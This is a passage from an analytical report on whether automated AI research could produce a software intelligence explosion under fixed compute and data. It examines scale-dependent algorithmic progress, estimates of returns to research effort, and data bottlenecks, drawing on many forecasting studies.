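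If this account is right, a large part of measured algorithmic progress required no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in being trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

### How much rests on extrapolation

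The larger figures depend on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The biggest transformer in the study had 29 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the largest GPT-2. All the final experiments took three days on eight older chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest LSTM runs used under 10^17 operations, so the comparison for 2023 extends the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude.

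Small errors in α have large effects over that distance. If the gap between the two values of α were 25% smaller or larger, while the curves still matched the measurements at 10^16 operations, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. In every version the researchers tried, most of the gain still came from the two scale-dependent changes.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Developers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but almost nobody has studied how to scale up LSTMs. Better LSTM settings could narrow the gap or change how it grows. One earlier study of speech models also found that transformers gain more from compute than LSTMs do, but other studies found that changing a model's design has little effect on how much it gains.

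The error could be in the opposite direction for some improvements. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which mixture-of-experts designs save more compute in larger runs. One estimates a sevenfold saving for runs of 10^22 operations, and the other a twentyfold saving for runs of 10^20. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold saving. Forethought also expects the benefit of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models to depend on scale. This method rewards a model for correct answers, so it can't teach much to one too weak to find any. But nobody has measured how the benefit changes with compute.

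Whitfill and colleagues provide some evidence against strong scale dependence. They compared two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained by much the same method. Time horizons rose with training compute at about the same rate in both families, even though they used different algorithms. However, both families consist of recent transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues also found that old and new transformers benefit similarly from scale. The result is therefore consistent with the gains from switching from LSTMs to transformers depending heavily on scale and later gains depending on it little.

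That switch began in 2017, so even measuring it precisely would reveal little about the improvements companies are finding now. Ho observed in early 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which an advantage that grows only with larger runs can't explain.

### Progress in runs of a fixed size

The improvement in algorithms at a fixed model size is a better guide to how much progress is possible on fixed compute. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. The model has about 124 million parameters, and every entry uses the same data and runs on eight identical chips.

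Gundlach compares the records with the original GPT-2 and estimates that efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 30-fold in total. Including better data and better use of it would raise the annual factor to about 2.2, but that figure relies on uncertain details of how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

The contest casts some doubt on the laboratory experiments, which account for only a 2.85-fold gain at this scale from 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun trend implies 6.8-fold. Some of the contestants' tricks may work only for this particular model, but Gundlach thinks his team probably missed some innovations too.

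An earlier version of the experimental paper gives a similar rate when every training run is held at 10^18 operations. At that size, algorithms improved 155-fold. Gundlach averages this gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.6 times a year. Forethought averages it over 2017 to 2025 and gets a doubling every 13 months, or about 1.9 times a year. Nearly all of the gain came from the transformer.

If efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year, it doubles about every 18 months, compared with every eight months in the 2024 study. This slower rate could greatly delay the start of an explosion. After an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling would take a little over two months, instead of the 11 days in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Their definition of software progress also includes post-training and more efficient ways of running models, so the true doubling time could lie between the two.

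### Byrnes's breakdown

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives an even lower figure for the part of progress that most resembles invention. He thinks headline rates combine several kinds of improvement that behave differently.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, optimisers | The transformer, plus probably less than tenfold since 2018 |
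| Longer context windows | Methods that let a model take in more text at once | Very important, but he has no figure |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster code, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 20-fold from a crude starting point, with a ceiling |
| Better data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Important, but hard to quantify |
| New abilities | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, image input | Not a gain in efficiency |

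A tenfold gain since 2018 is only about 30% a year. Byrnes, who says he is far from an expert and has no experience of training language models, checks his account against the falling cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could be the product of sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimisation and eightfold from better data.

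These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. They also leave only a 100-fold gain for everything except cheaper hardware. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain from algorithms, although they matched GPT-2's loss rather than its test scores.

Byrnes's view conflicts with that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that algorithms and hardware use were together becoming about four times as efficient each year. He said leading companies regularly find efficiency gains, most of them small, some around twofold and a few around tenfold.

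Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity, then buys more chips, and the larger system reaches only 40%. When its engineers get back to 60%, they have made a 1.5-fold improvement, but the company is using each chip no better than before, and the new chips are already counted in the growth of compute. On fixed compute, engineers would not have to keep making up such losses. However, Amodei has seen a leading company's private results, which Byrnes has not.

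### What freezing compute would do

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger for a software intelligence explosion with a deliberately extreme formula. Analysts normally assume that capability depends on effective compute, A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. As long as A is below T, this gives the same result as the normal formula. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T².

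Suppose T is 100 and A is 50, so capability is 5,000. Doubling A raises capability to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, leaves capability at 10,000 because the company's training runs are too small to use the better algorithms. If T then doubled to 200, capability would rise to 40,000 without any new research.

The formula also shows how the historical record could be misleading. Analysts who calculate efficiency by dividing capability by compute would get min(A, T). If A were already larger than T, they would get T, and would report that algorithms were improving four- or fivefold a year when only compute was growing. On fixed compute, this apparent progress would stop at once. If A were still far below T, automated researchers could make a great deal of progress before reaching the limit, but the historical record doesn't show how far away it is.

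Real algorithms are less extreme than this. On the fitted curves, a transformer keeps its full advantage over an LSTM if the size of the run is fixed, but the advantage stops growing. A company could also enlarge its biggest run once, without buying chips, by taking compute from experiments. If final runs use a tenth of its research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the biggest run could grow at most tenfold, and a run that large would leave no compute for experiments until it finished.

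Limits on compute would also be more effective if algorithmic progress depended on larger training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 operations and also restrict research on algorithms, partly because efficiency improves threefold a year, which would gradually let developers train more capable models within the cap. Forethought argues that if most of this improvement came from growing runs, the cap would stay effective for longer and there would be less need to restrict research.

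### The room left at today's scale

If compute were frozen now, companies could still do very large training runs. The largest are approaching 10^27 operations, about 100,000 times the size of the runs in Gundlach and colleagues' 2023 comparison. Companies already have enough compute for any algorithm that needs no more than this, and researchers may have missed many such algorithms.

Forethought describes each increase in scale as making new improvements possible. Researchers have had years to explore what works in small training runs, but little time to explore what works only in the largest. Automated researchers could look for these newer improvements even if training runs stopped growing. If the explosion began after training runs had grown to 10^32 operations, they would have still more improvements to find.

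Forethought concludes that scale dependence could make an intelligence explosion either less or more likely. Progress at fixed compute has been slower than people thought, which is evidence against an explosion. But if each scale offers different improvements, slow progress at small scales is a weaker guide to what is possible at large ones. This adds uncertainty, but it doesn't show that many improvements are available at the largest scale reached so far. If AI could exhaust the improvements at that scale in a few months, there would be a burst of progress, and the company would then need larger training runs to continue.

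### Redirecting the search

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Companies expected to have much more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well in large runs and had little reason to look for ones that make the best use of a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, or if a company told its AI researchers to make progress with fixed compute, researchers could look for the second kind instead, a shift economists call directed technical change. Academic laboratories, which can't afford large runs, already do some of this work.

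On this view, the scale dependence of past algorithms reflects what researchers wanted and is little evidence of what they could have found. Ho, who is less optimistic, thinks improvements that greatly raise capability at a given level of training compute are probably hard to find, because otherwise someone would have found them already. But if companies weren't looking for such improvements, their failure to find them is weak evidence that none exist.

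The speedrun is a small test of how much training improves when people look for gains at a fixed size. Its contestants have kept setting records, but efficiency at that size rose only about 1.6 times a year, even including the years before the contest began. The contest attracts far less effort than a leading company could devote to the problem, and its rules forbid many changes, including changes to the data. It therefore shows that algorithms can improve without larger runs, but not how fast a well-funded search could improve them.

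After weighing these points, Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before. He notes that higher estimates of past progress would make one more likely, but the dependence on growing compute makes one less likely, and existing models of an explosion leave that dependence out. He still puts about a 15% chance on five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

### What small experiments can reveal

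Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that researchers can sometimes recognise scale-dependent algorithms without very large runs, which would make these algorithms easier to discover on fixed compute. The team detected the transformer's growing advantage with models far smaller than GPT-2, by training each design at many sizes and comparing the slopes of their scaling curves. A company could use the same method to screen new designs and save its large runs for the few whose advantage appears to grow with scale. Gundlach also reports that speedrun improvements developed on the 124-million-parameter model brought similar gains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

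Small experiments can also be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small runs and fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake. An algorithm might make small models worse and large ones better, and researchers who tested it only on small models would discard it.

The Kaplan rule shows how costly such an error can be. OpenAI's researchers compared models of many sizes, but later work found that they had misjudged the trend, partly because the models were too small. The mistake hardly mattered in runs like the ones they had tested, but it became expensive as companies applied the rule to much larger runs. DeepMind corrected it two years after OpenAI published the rule, following a series of large, costly experiments.

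Automated researchers on fixed compute would have one advantage over the people who made that mistake. Their largest training run would not keep growing, so they would need to predict results only up to a size the company had already reached and could check directly. But each check at that size would use compute the company also needed for other experiments and for running the automated researchers.

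## Whether returns to research effort diminish too fast

Whether automated research would keep accelerating depends on how fast algorithms improve and how much extra research each improvement takes. If efficiency tripled each year while the number of researchers grew tenfold, r would be about 0.5 and the feedback loop would fade. If the same efficiency gains came with only 50% more researchers a year, r would be about 2.7 and progress would speed up.

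### Ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared US productivity with the research that went into raising it. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year, or about 2.5-fold in total, while research input grew by 5.15% a year, or almost 30-fold. Dividing productivity growth by research growth gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom's own method gives 0.32. If AI research had returns that low, the feedback loop would fade quickly.

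The evidence behind these figures is weaker than it looks. Erdil and colleagues refitted the data and got an r of 0.25, but they could not rule out that research input, as Bloom measured it, had no effect on productivity. The estimate therefore holds only if we already assume that research drove the growth.

Returns in a single industry can be much higher. Davidson estimated that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending on hardware, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Forethought says these figures may be somewhat too high. Ideas were getting harder to find in this industry too, since an r of 5 means that each halving of cost takes about 15% more research than the one before. With an r of 0.27, each doubling of productivity takes about 13 times as much research as the last. The loop speeds up as long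 as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, so ideas can get harder to find without preventing an explosion.

Some improvements in AI, such as removing duplicate text from training data or finding the best balance between model size and data, can be made only once, so researchers must keep finding new kinds for efficiency to keep growing.

### When the ratio of growth rates is misleading

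The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This works if both have grown exponentially for long enough to settle into a steady relationship. But if a team of constant size spends three years making easy improvements, its research input has not grown, so the ratio is infinite whatever the true returns are. The ratio can also understate r in a field where many people have just been hired, because progress may not yet reflect the larger workforce.

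The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers update often. Erdil and colleagues measured how much the computation it needed to play at a given strength fell between 2013 and 2024, and counted the tests that volunteers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. But fitting the full growth model to 255 measurements gave an r of only 0.83. In that model, 23% more tests each year could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish improved faster than that for a while, helped by a jump in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

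Even a well-fitted model can be wrong if it counts the wrong research. Suppose efficiency doubles in a year when one company's research staff doubles and the whole field grows by 40%. Then r is one if the model counts the company's staff and about two if it counts the whole field. Counting only language researchers would miss some of the effort behind language models, which use a technique called residual connections that came largely from work on image recognition.

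The threshold of r = 1 is exact for efficiency in running a model, but most of the available data are about efficiency in training one. The same threshold applies to training efficiency only if doubling it adds as much research labour as doubling the number of copies of the model.

### The estimates

Erdil and colleagues estimated r in five kinds of software.

| Field | What became more efficient | Research input | r | 90% interval |
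|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Computation needed to play at a given strength | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Compute needed for training | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of practice needed | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Linear programming (a form of optimisation) | Computation needed to solve problems | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
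| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Computation needed to solve problems | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above one. The chess interval follows from a standard error of 0.15.

For the four fields other than chess, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They started with a deliberately vague assumption, that r could plausibly be anything from 0.03 to 37, and used this average to narrow it. For image recognition, the resulting estimate is almost identical to the simple ratio of growth rates, 1.45. If that ratio were as far off as it was for chess, the true r would be about 0.5. Nobody has the detailed record needed to check this.

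Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate because chess has the best data, while Forethought gives more weight to image recognition because it most resembles the research that leading AI companies do. The chess estimate is also limited because its input is a count of tests. It therefore measures the returns to running more experiments at least as much as the returns to more thinking, and a company with fixed compute could not easily run more experiments.

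Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added language models, using the number of published papers as the input. Their central estimates of r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models were all above one, with language models the highest, but the uncertainty was again large. Ho and Whitfill think that counting only AI companies' own staff and compute probably underestimates r, because companies also use ideas from universities, where staff and compute have grown more slowly. But academic ideas may matter less if few of them work in very large training runs.

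Forethought's best guess was higher, between 1 and 4 before any allowance for fixed compute. It started from the estimates by Erdil and colleagues and added a rough figure for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests an r of about 4, but the same method overstated the returns in chess almost threefold. Forethought then judged that counting improvements made after the main stage of training could as much as double r, and that counting new abilities could perhaps double it again.

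### Correcting for compute

All these estimates come from years when researchers had more and more compute. Forethought allowed for this by halving its range, to between about 0.5 and 2. Ho and Whitfill calculated a correction using figures for OpenAI since late 2022. They expressed yearly growth in natural logarithms, so that growth rates can be added and divided:

- Algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.1, or about threefold a year.
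- Staff grew by 0.85, or about 2.3-fold.
- Compute spending grew by 1.3, or about 3.7-fold.

They gave compute two thirds of the weight in research and staff one third. The calculation is then:

growth of research input = (2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15

r with compute growing = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

r for cognitive labour alone = 1/3 × 0.96 = 0.32

The last step follows from holding compute fixed, because doubling labour alone raises the logarithm of total research input by only a third as much as doubling labour and compute together. The same correction applies to estimates based on counting papers. Chan and colleagues used central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and the correction reduces the highest to about 0.6. Ho and Whitfill conclude that it puts all their estimates below one.

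The result also depends on how fast algorithms have improved, which is itself in dispute.

| Efficiency growth per year | r with compute growing | r for labour alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times, as in the NanoGPT speedrun | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 3 times, as Ho and Whitfill assumed | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10 times, Ho's best guess in 2026 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The tenfold figure may suit this calculation better than the threefold one, because OpenAI uses its staff and compute on every stage of training and the threefold figure covers only the main stage. Even with the tenfold figure, r for labour stays below one. Efficiency would have to grow about 32-fold a year for r to reach one.

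The weight on compute comes from OpenAI's budget. In 2024, the company spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute was 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raised compute's share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used roughly the average. Weights of 59% and 75% give an r for labour of 0.40 and 0.23, respectively. Greenblatt gave compute a weight of only 40%, which would raise r to 0.64 with everything else unchanged. Using budget shares as weights assumes that the company splits its money in the most productive way.

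### The assumption behind the correction

The threefold cut assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which keeps labour's weight at one-third however plentiful labour becomes. If the elasticity were higher, r would eventually return to its uncorrected value, and if it were lower, labour's weight would shrink towards zero. Whitfill and Wu obtained one estimate above 1 and one below, so their data don't settle which case applies.

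People who expect an explosion reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If useful experiments multiplied as fast as automated researchers, the cut would not apply, and r would be 0.96 on Ho and Whitfill's figures, or 2.0 if algorithms improved tenfold a year. If experiments had to keep pace with the company's leading model, the cut would apply in full.

The other reply is that the correction accounts for the number of researchers but not their quality. If a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of research labour, as Greenblatt came to think, r for labour doubles. It would rise from 0.32 to 0.64, or from 0.67 to 1.3 if efficiency grows tenfold a year. The correction is therefore a good reason to doubt estimates of r only slightly above one. It does not rule out an explosion, because the result depends on how much research speeds up when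 researchers are smarter and experiments need less compute, which nobody has measured.

### Whether human records apply to AI researchers

Past estimates of r are based on workforces that grew by hiring people. New recruits may be less able than existing researchers, in which case headcount overstates the growth in research input and makes r look too low. Copies of an AI model don't have this problem because they are all equally capable.

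On the other hand, identical copies may be more likely than people to pursue the same ideas. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that using more agents and compute on a problem will bring more waste and repetition. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam similarly finds that more agents working in parallel solve many problems faster, but that the benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether, though he says there are fewer experiments on this than he would like. More duplication would lower λ, which lowers r unless β falls too.

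The growth model also sets no limit on how much work researchers can do at the same time. It predicts that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes, although experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which extra researchers help less and less until the software itself has improved. This would prevent an instant jump, but Ho and Whitfill say this version is harder to estimate from data. Faster thinking would shorten the parts of research that have to happen in sequence, but not the wait for an experiment that already uses all the available chips.

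The effect of intelligence is even harder to judge. Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would contribute little to AI research, so intelligence clearly matters. If it matters a great deal, r could be much higher than estimates based on human research. However, if analysts measured progress by intelligence instead of efficiency, they might find much slower growth, which would lower r.

### Whether r would fall

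A constant r already allows for ideas getting harder to find, since each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. r falls only if the difficulty starts to rise faster.

Forethought explains why r might stay steady for a long time. Suppose there are many possible improvements, requiring anywhere from days to centuries of research. Each time cumulative research doubles, ten more come within reach, and each makes AI 7% more efficient. Ten such gains roughly double efficiency, so r stays at about one. If the next doubling of research brings only five improvements within reach, efficiency rises by about 40% and r drops to about 0.5.

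Fixed compute could cause such a drop, because larger training runs would no longer make new improvements possible. Forethought accepts that returns might then diminish much faster than they have in the past.

How soon r falls also depends on how much improvement the existing chips still allow. Forethought points out that r is more likely to be above one if AI takes over research early, while many improvements remain.

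### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam uses a model built by Cunningham and colleagues to argue that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he says better data could change his estimate.

Naam's case rests partly on how little useful work extra AI activity seems to produce. He reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. At that rate, each doubling of tokens goes with about 7% more experiments. Naam also cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the pace of progress. If a company needs better AI just to maintain its pace, the growing difficulty of research is offsetting most of the benefit.

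The OpenAI figures are weak evidence about the value of AI's thinking. The number of experiments depends heavily on how many chips the company has, and generating more tokens does not add chips. AI might still have helped researchers choose better experiments, which a count would not show. The figures fit the view that compute limits research, but they don't measure how much the research improved.

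The estimate of five to ten times is also sensitive to the inputs. Using the same approach, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point of capability recently raised research productivity by up to 9%, against a threshold of about 15%. The threshold is less than twice that figure, although they thought 9% was probably too high.

The best answer to Naam is that the loop should look weak while people still do most of the research. Making AI 1% more productive raises total research effort by only about 0.1% if AI does a tenth of the work, compared with 1% if it does all of it. Suppose r would be exactly one, the threshold, under full automation. A company whose AI did between a tenth and a fifth of the research would then measure a loop only a tenth to a fifth as strong as the threshold requires. A weak loop today therefore doesn't show that returns would diminish too fast after full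 automation, though Naam is right that full automation would not make diminishing returns disappear.

Newer evidence also counts against his claim that there were no signs of acceleration. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks about twice as fast over one year as before, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and that METR described its estimate as substantially uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI has more than made up for ideas getting harder to find, at least for now. The estimate doesn't show that r is above one on fixed compute, because AI's growing share of the work could produce a temporary acceleration and Anthropic could add chips and staff.

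### Experiments that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should now run experiments. They mainly propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful improvements they find. Random assignment matters because companies usually give more compute to the people and projects they already expect to succeed.

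Suppose one group of teams gets a tenth of the usual compute. If compute has two thirds of the weight and the elasticity is one, those teams should progress at about 22% of the normal pace, ignoring duplicated effort. With Greenblatt's compute weight of 40%, they should progress at about 40% of the normal pace. If their measured pace were close to 100% of normal, researchers could do without most of their experiments, and the correction for compute would nearly vanish. A pace close to 10% would mean that progress depends almost entirely on compute.

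The company would also have to vary labour, for example by giving some teams twice as many AI agents, because a single comparison could not separate the weight on compute from the elasticity. If the elasticity is one, extra agents should speed up teams with little compute by the same percentage as teams with plenty. If the agents help only the teams with plenty of compute, the elasticity is below one, and a large automated workforce on fixed compute would soon run short of experiments. If they help the teams with little compute more, the elasticity is above one.

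The trials would have to be large, because important discoveries are rare and one lucky team could distort the result. Teams would also have to keep their findings secret from one another for a while, since a team with little compute could otherwise copy improvements from a team with more. A short trial might miss ways of saving compute that take longer to develop.

Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can make most of their discoveries with small runs, and compute limits them less. If many fail in large runs, a company must keep using compute for large tests.

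Researchers could also measure how much past progress came from better data by training old and new algorithms on both old and new data and comparing the gains. If most of the improvement came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, though AI systems might be able to improve data themselves by filtering it or creating new problems to train on.

Existing records could help show how much talent matters. If the same few people made most advances, even when they moved between companies with very different amounts of compute, skill would matter more than the budget weights imply. If most advances came from whichever company had the most chips, that would support the correction for compute, although the best researchers may choose to work there.

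## Whether fixed data would stop progress

AI developers improve models partly by changing their training data. A company that stopped collecting data might therefore lose some of the progress that forecasts of an explosion assume. How much it would lose depends on what "fixed data" rules out.

### Three meanings of fixed data

| What is fixed | What the company can still do | Would frozen inputs cause this? |
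|---|---|---|
| Human text | Buy worked examples from experts, learn from users, generate data | Yes |
| All data from outside the company | Filter and rewrite old data, generate new data, learn from its own experiments | Yes |
| All data, including data from its own models | Find better ways to learn from the same examples | No |

Losing new human text would matter least. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold each year.

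Losing all outside data would matter more, because companies now buy so much of it. Their spending on it has risen to billions of dollars a year, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from Transformer, a news site that covers AI. Much of the new data consists of experts' worked examples and training environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for succeeding. If its inputs were frozen, a company would have to make these itself. But it would keep everything it had already collected, and its experiments would still produce new information about AI research.

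The third meaning goes beyond frozen inputs. Models generate data on chips the company already owns, so only a deliberate rule would stop them.

### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that "a large fraction" of the gains analysts credit to algorithms came from data, a weaker claim than his title, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers trained early language models on barely filtered web pages. They now select text carefully, add large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code, and pay doctors and scientists to write questions and explain their answers. For reinforcement learning, they build close copies of popular websites where models can practise.

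Millidge's main example compares Qwen3, a 2025 model family, with Llama 2, from 2023. He considers their designs and training methods practically identical and attributes almost all of Qwen3's far better performance to its data. He also cites the Phi models, which improved substantially without growing, and the revenue of the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI, around $1 billion each.

He admits he gives no detailed evidence. Qwen3's training data was larger as well as better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality. It also targeted the skills that benchmarks test, which may make the improvement look larger than it is. Ho, in his review for Epoch AI, thinks better data explains a large part of past progress, but he isn't sure the numbers support this. Some studies tried to exclude synthetic data and distilled models and still found very fast progress.

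If Millidge is right, a lab that could not improve its data would progress much more slowly than labs have in the past. Its r would fall too, because estimates of r count gains from data as gains from research.

### Separating data from models

Millidge, like Ho and Whitfill, proposed an experiment to determine where the gains came from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, comes close to that experiment. The team chose one public model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

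At the largest budget, 10^19 operations, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both together improved efficiency by about 1.57 times a year, compared with 1.24 times for designs alone. A lab that never changed its dataset would have made a little under half as many efficiency doublings. If r were 1.2 with data improvements, it would fall to just under 0.6 without them.

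But a lab with fixed compute and data could still improve its dataset. Most of the collections came from the same web crawl, and their makers had found better ways to select text from it. The gain also didn't depend on having more text. The largest models in the experiment needed about 6 billion tokens by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, and the 2019 collection already had 9 billion. Ryan Greenblatt observed that automated researchers could make this kind of improvement by trying different selections and testing the resulting models. The team warns that selection can't continue forever, because the stock of text is finite.

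The split between data and designs may also differ in large models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful selection helps them more. Many design changes matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible. The team didn't test synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues allows for another explanation. In their formula, most of the gain came from growth in "effective data", as if each model had been trained on more text than it really was. This could mean that the text was better, or that better algorithms learned more from the same text. Ho calls the result weak evidence, because with small changes to the fitting method, most of the gain sometimes came from more efficient use of model size instead.

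### Learning more from the same text

Experiments show that better algorithms can learn more from a fixed body of text. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of text, with no limit on compute. With standard methods, models that read the text too many times began to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text. Much stronger limits on the size of the models' weights prevented this, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with enough compute, this approach needs 5.17 times less text than the standard one, and predict that the advantage would persist with larger datasets.

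Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain, in *q0*. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and saved a copy after every two passes through the text. After a warm-up, each copy learned partly from the predictions of the copy before it. The final system combined the copies' predictions, giving more weight to those that helped most on text kept out of training. They estimate that an ordinary method would need 12.9 times as much text to reach the same loss, and 16 times as much to match the system's average score on three benchmarks.

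The system made 960 passes through the text, which takes about 960 times as much compute as a single pass. These methods therefore replace missing data with compute, which is also fixed in a software intelligence explosion. A company would hardly have enough compute for hundreds of passes when training its largest models, but it might have enough to do this with a small body of valuable text, such as the first reports on a new training technique.

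Another method is to have a model rewrite its own training data. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this under the conditions of a company with fixed inputs. A model trained on 5 billion tokens rewrote those documents as tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists or mathematical explanations. A new model of the same size then trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The only outside help was 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, which were used to teach the first model how to do the task.

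At every model size up to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of original text and rewrites beat the best result from the original text alone. Roberts and colleagues counted the compute used for rewriting, but not the compute used to train the rewriter. Rewrites became more useful as the compute budget grew. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with a budget equivalent to three passes through the original text to 71% with a budget equivalent to 24 passes.

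Synthetic text from a stronger model can help too, but a company with fixed compute and data would have only its own models to generate it. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) generated text with a model much larger than the one they were training. Simple rewrites reduced the need for real text by a factor of 1.48 before the benefit levelled off. Inserting the larger model's explanations between parts of each document raised the factor to 1.80.

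These gains may shrink in larger models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that paraphrases add less as models grow. It projects that paraphrasing becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters, though the largest model tested had only 600 million. Roberts and colleagues dispute the projection because rewrites helped their 22-billion-parameter model. But that model had plenty of fresh text, and its rewrites came from an outside model trained with about ten times as much compute. Nobody has shown that a model of that size can gain from rewriting its own limited data.

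### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not stop it. He considers the amount of data, its quality and the range of skills it covers.

He expects the amount of data to matter least, because better software reduces the data a model needs and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. Even if data weren't fixed, fixed compute would limit how much text a company could train on, since each token takes compute to process.

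Data quality is a bigger problem. Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on human expertise. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Once AI surpasses the best experts, it will have to create better examples than any person could. Davidson thinks it can, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer are often easier than solving it. An AI can also spend a long time on one answer, and its successor can learn to produce answers of that quality quickly. Both methods use compute that the company also needs for experiments.

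The third problem is that AI will invent techniques nobody has written about. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have published many explanations of it and programs that use it. A new technique would come with only a few reports, and current models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. Automated researchers could therefore become less capable just as they made important discoveries. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax" and expects automated researchers to overcome it by generating many varied examples of each new technique and by finding algorithms that learn from fewer examples.

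Finally, Davidson argues that slower progress can still accelerate. Suppose AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems made both steps 50% longer, they would take six months and a month and a half. The second step would still take a quarter as long as the first. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

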